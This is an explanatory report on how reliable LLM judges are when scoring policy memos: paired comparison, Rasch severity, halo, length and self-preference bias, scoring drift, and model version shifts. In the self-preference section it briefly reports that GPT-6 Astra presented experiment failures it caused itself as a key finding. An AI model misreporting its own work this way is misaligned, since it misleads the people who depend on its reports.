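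*Sci2Pol*'s rubrics are a useful model for anyone writing criteria for policy texts, but the human check of its judge was too small to establish that the scores match expert opinion. Two evaluators reviewed ten sampled cases per task, and one policy expert labeled ten summaries as good or bad. Even if a judge agreed with an expert on nine of ten cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

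### From paired comparisons to a scale

Paired comparisons avoid rubric points altogether. The usual way to turn many verdicts into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If memo A has a score of *a* and memo B a score of *b*, then

P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Two memos with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison between them. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring memo a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. A program computes the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely.

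Suppose 20 raters compare memo A with memo B, and 15 prefer A. Another 20 compare B with C, and 12 prefer B. The odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, so the difference between their scores, *a* − *b*, is ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds of B beating C are 1.5 to 1, so *b* − *c* is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With *c* set to 0, the scores are 1.50 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that A would beat C 82 percent of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

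Counting wins would make B and C look almost level, since B won 17 of its 40 comparisons (42.5 percent) and C won 8 of 20 (40 percent). But half of B's comparisons were against the strongest memo, which Bradley-Terry takes into account. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that Liusie and colleagues found that counting wins and Bradley-Terry performed almost identically when judges had compared every pair, and that Bradley-Terry was slightly better when they had compared only some. This makes Bradley-Terry useful for large batches of long memos.

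Some systems need even fewer comparisons because they choose each new pair based on earlier results. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites Bramley's warning that this practice inflates the reliability figures.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that all the memos lie on a single scale of quality. Suppose the evenly divided experts in the earlier example compared two otherwise equal memos, one recommending the flat charge and the other parking fees with bus lanes. If each expert voted for the policy they favored, the model would give both memos the same score, and readers couldn't tell from the scores whether the experts found the memos equally good or disagreed about values.

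### Does comparison track quality better?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics and paired comparisons on 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, following instructions to make their depth, precision, judgment and other qualities excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 lawyers scored answers with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task, or compared them in pairs. The pooled comparisons put the three levels in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, while the pooled rubric scores reached only 0.15. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare a pair and 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric.

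Much of the 0.91 comes from pooling many comparisons. A single comparison favored the better answer only 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for rubric scores. But lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in a task, and if their errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores less because answers from different quality levels often received the same points. Yang and colleagues found that this happened about three-quarters of the time on individual criteria.

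These rubrics were specific to each task, so the result seems to conflict with Nagl's conclusion, but the two findings are about different questions. Nagl's evidence is mostly about whether a judge agrees with people who grade the same answers, often to the same standard. *JudgmentBench* tests whether scores recover differences in quality that the people who wrote the rubrics may never have tried to capture. Nagl adds that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at detecting those differences.

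A more serious problem with the comparisons is that the better answer was also the longer one in 99 percent of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7 percent of these comparisons, down from 70.3 percent before the rewriting.

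To separate length from other qualities, Yang and colleagues assume that length helps the excellent answer when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Solving these gives 0.133 for *L* and 0.07 for *Q*. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57 percent of the time, not far above the 54 percent for rubric scores. Some of *L* may not be bias, because longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. Even so, the headline gap of 0.91 to 0.15 greatly overstates how much better paired comparison is at detecting quality.

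The evidence on model judges is also mixed. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested picked the better answer more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 did worse with the rubric partly because deductions for faults canceled the extra points that better answers had earned, which a different rubric might avoid. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparison also beat absolute scoring. But when Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four US law school finals using the professor's rubric, comparing scripts in pairs was no better than scoring them one at a time. A good rubric may provide most of the benefit of comparison.

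### Model judges in school writing assessment

The largest use of paired comparison by model judges is probably in schools. No More Marking, a British company, first asked a language model to mark each piece of writing separately, but the model made baffling errors and often disagreed with teachers. The company then switched to having models compare pieces in pairs. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by students in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the model judges agreed with 83 percent of those decisions.

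*The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that two people agree about 85 percent of the time. Since a random choice between two texts would be right half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.66 and 0.70. Large disagreements were rare. The model and the teacher were more than 80 points apart in only 324 cases, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. No More Marking says that people caused all of the largest disagreements, for example by misjudging a good piece in poor handwriting.

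These are the company's own results for a product it sells, and its staff decided who was at fault. Still, the large number of comparisons is good evidence that models can rank children's writing about as well as teachers can. The results are weaker evidence about memos, because a teacher can quickly form an overall impression of a short piece of writing, but the quality of a 3,000-word memo may depend on one assumption in its traffic forecast. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, raises a similar doubt about judging extended essays by skimming them.

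No More Marking recommends that models make 90 percent of the comparisons and teachers make 10 percent. It says teachers then see every piece twice, which implies about 20 comparisons per piece. The teachers' comparisons also let the company keep checking whether the models still judge as teachers do.

### Reasons and an absolute standard

AQA points out that it is often unclear what judges based their comparisons on, which makes it hard for a student to appeal. A model judge can write a reason for each verdict, but a memo's final place depends on many verdicts, including some between other memos. An analyst who learns only that a draft came 14th out of 20 does not know what to fix. Scoring passage A with the task-specific rubric above would show that it needs an estimate of the burden on low-income drivers.

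A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the memos is good enough to use. Adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score leaves all the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The scores are therefore unique only "up to a constant shift" (*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, 2026).

One remedy is to include a text whose quality is already known. A ministry could add a memo that a New Zealand panel had scored 3, the level at which a paper can be used for a decision, and fix its Bradley-Terry score at 0. A draft that scored −0.5 would beat the memo only 38 percent of the time and would fall below the standard. Another remedy is to combine comparison with absolute rating. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a model first ranks search results by comparing them and then rates each one on five criteria. Search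 results are much simpler than memos, though, and Nagl reports that nobody has yet tested judging legal answers by comparing them with known texts and giving a reason for each criterion.

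## Systematic errors in scores: severity, halo, length and self-preference

Even with a good rubric or reference memo to clarify the task, a judge may make the same kind of error on every text. It may score everything too low, reward padding or prefer its own writing. Unlike random errors, these do not cancel out in an average of many scores.

### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than others do. When a judge gives a memo a low score, the memo may be weak or the judge may be harsh, and a single score can't show which. Researchers who study human examiners separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model, which compares the scores that several raters gave to the same texts:

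log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = text quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives level *k* on some criterion, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level just below. The left side is therefore the log of the odds of level *k* against level *k* − 1.

Text quality has one value for each memo, whoever scores it. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion. For example, most memos state their problem clearly, but fewer support their forecasts with evidence. Rater severity has one value for each rater, which applies to every memo and criterion. Step difficulty allows some score levels to be harder to reach than others, so moving from 4 to 5 may require a larger improvement in quality than moving from 2 to 3.

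Suppose the congestion-charge memo has a quality of 1.5, the evidence criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from level 3 to level 4 has a difficulty of 0.4. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.6, and level 4 is e^0.6, or 1.8, times as likely as level 3. For a rater with a severity of 1.6, the right side is −1.0, and level 3 is 2.7 times as likely as level 4. The second rater will probably give the same memo a lower score.

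### How much model judges differ

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses a version of this model, with an extra term for repeated runs, to audit 12 LLM judges on 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The essays included 1,400 in English and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and all are older than today's leading models. Each scored every Portuguese essay three times. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

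| Judge | Average gap from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, scored essays 219 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe. That gap is 2.72 Rasch units, which means the odds of an essay receiving the higher of two neighboring levels were about 15 times as great with Llama as with Sonnet. Yet all 12 correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because it stays the same when a judge lowers every score by the same amount. Someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points lower than people did.

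The human scores came from online correction services that give little information about their raters, so the zero point is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the spread between the judges. For the English essays, Sunkavalli had scores from two trained raters, whose averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale. The most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15 to 33 percent, depending on the set of essays. A group of 11 judges is more likely than a pair of people to include an extreme, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

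A judge's severity also depends on what it grades and the instructions it gets. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient in Portuguese, but in English it scored below the human raters by an average of 19 percent of the scale. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed which judges were most severe, while rewording the Portuguese rubric left their order nearly the same. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

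The Rasch model assumes that a rater is equally severe with good and bad texts, but some judges are not. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this pattern comes from luck in the human scores. Essays in the top fifth have had more good luck than most, so even a fair judge would tend to score them lower.

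To avoid the problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. In two of the four sets, all 11 judges still pulled scores toward the middle. The third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern was mostly reversed. If judges compress the scores of policy memos, an excellent memo will lose more points than a mediocre one, and adding the same number of points to every score won't correct this.

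Severity may matter less when someone is choosing between judges. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change the judges' ranking by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance alone could produce. The test was cautious, so smaller real effects remain possible.

### Same ranking, different decisions

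Suppose two judges score the congestion-charge memo and four others, and a ministry passes every memo that scores at least 70.

| Memo | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 82 | 72 |
| School buildings | 74 | 64 |
| Flood defenses | 71 | 61 |
| Housing permits | 66 | 56 |
| Library hours | 58 | 48 |
| **Memos passed** | **3** | **1** |

The judges rank the memos identically, and their scores correlate at 1.00. But the ministry would accept the school and flood memos under Judge 1 and send them back for more work under Judge 2. Judge 2 is 10 points harsher than Judge 1. If the gap were 22 points, about the spread in the audit, Judge 2 would fail all five memos. A paired comparison avoids this problem because a judge that is equally harsh on both memos can still pick the better one.

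Severity had large effects on pass-fail decisions in the audit. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. On one of the English sets, the median judge wrongly failed 66 percent of all essays, while a trained human rater, measured against the same second rater, wrongly failed 4 percent.

### Correcting for severity

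The simplest correction uses an anchor set, a batch of texts with trusted human scores. The judge scores the anchor set, and the user adds the average gap to every later score. If Judge 2 averages 10 points below the experts on 30 memos, the ministry adds 10. Linear equating also corrects for a judge whose scores are too bunched or too spread out:

corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (raw score − judge mean)

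Sunkavalli added a test of these corrections after registering the study. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. Adding the average gap reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating with 100 essays reduced it to 154, although the difference from 160 may be due to chance. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the small anchor set.

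Calibrating on 30 essays therefore gave 29 of the 37 points of improvement achieved by the best method. That is most of the error calibration can remove, but over four-fifths of the original error remains, partly because calibration shifts or stretches a judge's scale without changing how it ranks the essays. Some of the remaining error also comes from the human scores. With 100 anchor essays, Nova Lite's wrongful fails dropped from 56 to 10 percent of essays, but its wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 percent. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided.

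Since severity changes with the rubric and the material, a ministry would need to calibrate with its own memos and rubric. It would also need to recalibrate whenever it changed models, because all five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
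| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement with people would stay about the same while severity shifted. Users who track agreement may therefore notice that something has changed, but they can't tell from kappa whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. On average, recalibrating on 100 essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift.

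### What averaging repeated runs can fix

Running a judge several times and averaging the scores is a common precaution. It reduces only the part of the error that changes from run to run. Write the judge's score on run *i* as

score = quality + *J* + *e*ᵢ

where *J* is the judge's own error on that text, the same in every run, and *e*ᵢ is run noise with variance *V*. The average of *k* runs is quality + *J* + (*e*₁ + ... + *e*ₖ)/*k*. If the noise is independent between runs, the sum in brackets has variance *kV*. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves *V*/*k*. Nothing has happened to *J*, so across judges and texts

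error variance = judge variance + run variance / *k*

In the audit, the run variance was 1,877. The judge variance, which combines severity with each judge's disagreements about particular essays and topics, was 7,764. These figures measure each judge against the average of all 12 judges.

| Runs averaged | Error variance | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,641 | 98 |
| 3 | 8,390 | 92 |
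| 10 | 7,952 | 89 |
| 100 | 7,783 | 88 |

A hundred runs cost a hundred times as much as one and remove about a tenth of the typical error. The judges were already consistent, with nine of the twelve reaching a reliability of 0.80 in a single run and the other three in two, but their scores were less accurate than a trained person's on most of the material. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average score over three runs differed more from the human scores than the two human raters differed from each other.

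Averaging different judges can also reduce *J*, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays lower than people did, so the panel's average would still be 88 points too low.

Repeated runs help more when a judge is erratic. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each. When comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61 percent of the time. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, the majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run. Turning off the randomness made each model's verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Three runs seem sensible for a policy memo, mainly because a wide spread in their scores is a reason not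 to trust a narrow pass or fail.

### Halo

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. A judge impressed by the clear prose of the congestion-charge memo might score its evidence too highly. High correlations between criterion scores don't prove halo, though, because good analysts tend to be good at several things.

Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each criterion score from the essay's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge who scores an essay higher than the model predicts on one criterion tends to do the same on the others, the residuals correlate, which suggests halo.

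The judges showed less halo than human raters when Sunkavalli had them score the same English essays on the same criteria. On one set of essays, the median judge's residuals had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, the figure was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had shown the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones.

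Sunkavalli considers the question open. The human raters' figures changed a lot depending on whether the model included the judges, and Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

There is clearer evidence that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score 125 essays this way, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions in five of the six models. But this method multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria.

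Splitting the rubric is worth the extra cost if an analyst wants to know which part of a memo is weak. It may not make the total score more accurate, since in RAND's earlier test on argumentative essays GPT-4o made larger errors with a split rubric than with a whole one.

### Changing one feature at a time

Some errors depend on features of the text, such as its length or layout. To detect them, a researcher compares the scores of two versions of a text that have the same content but differ in one feature. Run noise can hide a small effect. In the audit, its standard deviation was about 43 points out of 1,000, or 4.3 out of 100, so the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points on the 100-point scale. A ministry would need around 40 pairs of memos to detect a 2-point effect on that scale with reasonable confidence.

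RAND's Judge Reliability Harness makes such testing easier. Dev and colleagues designed it to generate and run tests on any judge, and users can configure the tests for the material they grade. They list sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for wordy answers, and self-preference among the known problems that motivated the tool. A ministry that rewrote its rubric would have to run the tests again.

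Researchers can also search for biases that nobody has thought to test. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers in which one is better. A second model rewrites the worse answer to add a suspect feature, such as extra length, while trying to keep it worse. If the judge picks the worse answer more often, the feature counts as a bias. The second model also reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes and proposes further features to test.

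Across seven small open models, the added features raised the average error rate from 42.5 to 49.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. This increase is probably somewhat inflated, because Lai and colleagues kept only the features that raised errors on the same test set. They found fewer biases in the larger Qwen2.5 models, but on a harder test they built with the same method, four of five leading models did no better than guessing.

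One bias found in language model judges is a preference for answers that match the source or reference text exactly, even when another answer is equally good. A judge with this bias would be especially poor at grading a memo that makes a sound case against the reference memo's recommendation.

**Length.** An experimenter can test for length bias by padding the congestion-charge memo with repetition and background that don't help the mayor decide. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the excellent answer 44 percent of the time when the weaker one was longer, down from 70 percent. A model judge that matched those lawyers perfectly would share their preference for length, so high agreement with people does not rule out length bias.

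Length is a legitimate sign of quality when the extra words cover something the task requires. Another 400 words comparing all four options by their effect on low-income drivers should raise the memo's score, but 400 words on the history of road pricing should not. This makes length hard to correct for. Suppose memos that compare all the options are 400 words longer on average and deserve 5 more points. A program that estimated the effect of length by comparing them with shorter memos, then subtracted it, would remove the 5 points they deserve. It should instead estimate the effect by comparing memos with padded copies that have the same content. A word limit also helps because it leaves less room for padding.

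Showing the judge each pair in both orders, as Chen, Dong and colleagues do, reveals and reduces order bias. If the judge picks the congestion-charge memo 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the average preference is 60 percent, and order shifts the result by 10 percentage points in either direction. Rerunning the comparison in a single order would repeat the bias. When the judge ranks memos, the program can shuffle them between runs.

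Researchers can test for formatting bias by changing only the headings, bullets and bold type and keeping every word. The effect can be small. When Chen, Chen and colleagues edited short scientific claims this way, only 3 percent of verdicts changed. Formatting could matter more in a long memo. A ministry can remove it before the judge scores the evidence and the argument, then restore it before the judge scores clarity, because headings help readers find information such as the costs.

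**Authority.** An experimenter can test whether a judge defers to authority by attributing the forecast of a 15 percent fall in traffic to "a leading transport economist" in one version and to "an analyst" in the other. Lai and colleagues' average covers many biases, so it can't show how much harm this one does. Citing a source, like length, is sometimes a legitimate reason for a higher score. A reader can check a reference to the city's traffic counts, but an impressive title does not make a forecast well founded. Replacing names with neutral labels while the judge scores the argument, and checking the sources separately, should reduce the effect without ignoring the quality of the evidence.

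### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. The equal-quality condition matters because a strong model that ranks its own memo first may be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) reported a test of self-preference that used other judges' rankings to control for answer quality. Eight models answered medical questions, then ranked their own and one another's answers. Every model favored its own answers, even the models whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did.

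That is a large shift in a field of eight where GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average ranks of 4.30, 4.39 and 4.62. Making any one of them the only judge could easily change their order. Neither the position of the answers nor explicit information about which model wrote them explained the bias, so removing the model's name from a memo is unlikely to eliminate it.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own output, nine were biased against it, and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest biases in its own favor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest against itself. Open-ended writing produced significant bias in more models than any other type of task. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so a ministry can't use either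 to predict whether, or how much, its judge will favor memos written by the same model.

The right remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out several explanations. A model's outputs may be better, or the model may favor familiar text. It may also rate a certain style highly and write in that style, in which case it would also favor a person who wrote the same way. Differences in quality cannot be the whole explanation, because earlier studies cited in the paper found that models favor their own outputs, and those of related models, even after accounting for quality.

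*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separates quality from bias by using tasks with objectively correct answers. Policy memos have no answer key, so the best available substitute is the scores that experts and unrelated models give to the same memo.

If self-preference comes from style or familiarity, rewriting the text should reduce it. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that judges became more accurate after changes that disguised authorship, although some kinds of change did not help. It also reports that stronger models are better judges overall but lose more accuracy when their own answer is wrong.

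Suppose a model writes the congestion-charge memo and wrongly assumes that no driver will avoid the fee by traveling before it starts each morning. When the same model judges the memo, it may accept that assumption because it would make it again, even if someone has rewritten every sentence and the model doesn't recognize the work as its own. A judge from a different developer is more likely to catch the mistake, though it may make the same assumption.

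In professional research, leading models still make mistakes that a judge would need to catch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the previous round that suggests what a judge could miss if it shared the writer's mistaken beliefs. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with other models but limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that made the same mistake would give credit for the finding, although a competent reviewer would see that the experiment was faulty.

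A ministry that ranks staff memos against AI-written ones could test its judge on pairs in which its experts clearly prefer the staff memo, and count how often the judge picks the AI-written one. If the judge favors memos by other models as often as its own, it probably has a general bias toward machine writing rather than a self-preference. Either bias would lower the ranking of better staff memos.

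## How scoring standards drift over time

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, which assumes that the rater is as harsh with the last memo as with the first. Drift is a change over time in the standard a rater applies, and researchers use the word for three problems. A person grading 200 memos may become harsher or more lenient. The people who wrote the rubric may change what they mean by it as they read. Or a developer may replace the language model behind a judge while the rubric stays the same.

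### Rater drift

Most evidence on how human scoring standards drift comes from exam marking. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in stabilizing the judgment process*, distinguished drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. If standards drift within a session, a memo's score depends on when the rater reads it. If they differ between sessions, this year's average can't be compared with last year's.

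In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of essay raters on California's Golden State Examination in five successive periods. The raters drifted toward the mean, so their standards apparently became more alike. This helps raters agree late in the scoring, but an essay scored early by a harsh rater would probably have received a higher score in the last period. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduces drift, but the comparison failed, which they attributed to contamination among the group leaders who passed the feedback on.

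Raters can also change in ways other than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analyzed ratings from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed as scoring progressed, and others changed how they used the score scale. A check on average scores could miss both changes. For example, a rater who stops giving 1s and 5s may still average 3.

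*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable between 2002 and 2014 on the writing section of a national exam in English as a foreign language. A correction based on how harshly an official scored last year might therefore be wrong this year.

Research proposals resemble policy memos more than exam essays do. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would be repeated. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was 0.59. On a scale of 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points to show clearly that their opinion had changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the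 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. This looks more like inconsistency than a general shift in standards.

Zhang and colleagues show how rating an unchanged text in both rounds can guard against a false conclusion. They tuned a model judge to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea had gained 0.44. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. The interval ran from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, so a real improvement is still possible.

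Drift can have little effect on final scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes research by company staff Palermo, Bunch and Ridge on a multi-state school testing program from 2016 to 2018. They measured raters' severity using responses that experts had already scored. Essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Shifts in opposite directions partly offset each other, and a student's total combines many questions, but neither safeguard applies to a memo graded once by one official.

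Researchers can also build drift into the Rasch model itself. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* gives each rater a separate severity for each day and links it to the previous day's. To test the model, the researchers had ten raters score 134 essays over four days, with the essays in a different random order for each rater. Random ordering matters because if officials read memos as they arrive and the late ones are worse, falling scores could come from the memos or from the raters. The researchers also told five other raters to drift, including one who became harsher every day, so that they knew what drift the model should detect.

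When a model judge scores each memo in a separate run, fatigue and earlier memos cannot affect its scores. The scores will still vary from run to run, but the standard should change only when someone changes the rubric, the settings or the model.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that graders discover their criteria while grading in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests yes-or-no criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it on 100 outputs from a model that picked out the names mentioned in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept revising those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift.

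Participants' standards drifted in two ways. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two of the latter began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entries were proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier marks.

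Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading outputs. Their study had nine participants and a short task, so it can show that criteria drift happens, but not how much it changes scores. Reinterpreting criteria is probably the more dangerous form of drift, because graders may lower a standard to fit what the model usually produces. If nearly every AI-written memo left out running costs, for example, graders might stop treating the omission as a fault.

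Suppose two graders are scoring 100 memos, with 4 points for a feasible recommendation. They take "feasible" to mean that the city has the money and staff. After 30 memos, they read one that recommends a congestion charge the city has no legal power to impose, and they realize that "feasible" should also mean legally possible. The new definition is better, but six of the first 30 memos face a legal obstacle and have already received all 4 points. If the graders carry on, those six will keep points that later memos lose for the same flaw. The graders should write down the new definition, regrade the first 30 memos on feasibility, and give the model judge the new wording.

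Later studies suggest that revised criteria are not always better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than by their relevance or authenticity. In contrast, the researchers in the Duke study gave each criterion about the same weight in both rounds, though they couldn't change their list of eight criteria.

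Some recent tools make use of changes in criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people work out scoring rules by comparing outputs within and across score levels. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training as new faults appear. The added criteria often covered evidence, practical feasibility and the handling of uncertainty, all of which belong in a rubric for policy memos. But because the criteria change, a score from late in training doesn't mean the same thing as an early one.

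Rewriting a rubric doesn't guarantee that judges will apply it as intended. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model that saw no human scores edited the parts of each rubric on which a panel of judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for grading health advice and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but did so in only 17 percent of cases in one set and 32 percent in another. A small, older model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Still, the ministry should run its judge on the six legally doubtful memos with both the old and new wording, and check that their feasibility scores fall under the new wording.

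### When a new model replaces the judge

All five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit shifted severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, published in October, show that a replacement can also do damage that an average conceals. They describe a judge's score as

score = *g*(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + ... + *b*)

Each *z* is the judge's assessment of one quality of the text, such as its evidence, and each *w* is the weight on that quality. The constant *b* raises or lowers every total, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change the constant, the weights or how steeply *g* rises. Suppose the old version gave three memos scores of 82, 74 and 74.

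| What changes | New scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 77, 69, 69 | Add 5 points to every new score |
| Direction | 76, 80, 70 | Rescore every memo with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Resolution | 75, 75, 75 | Don't use the new judge |

If a judge starts scoring memos on different qualities, no formula can convert its old scores into new ones, because two memos that both scored 74 might now score 80 and 70. A judge may also start giving every memo the same score, and those scores can't be used to compare the memos.

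Zhang and Yang tested three replacements on proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions, keeping the prompt and settings the same. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Replacement | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
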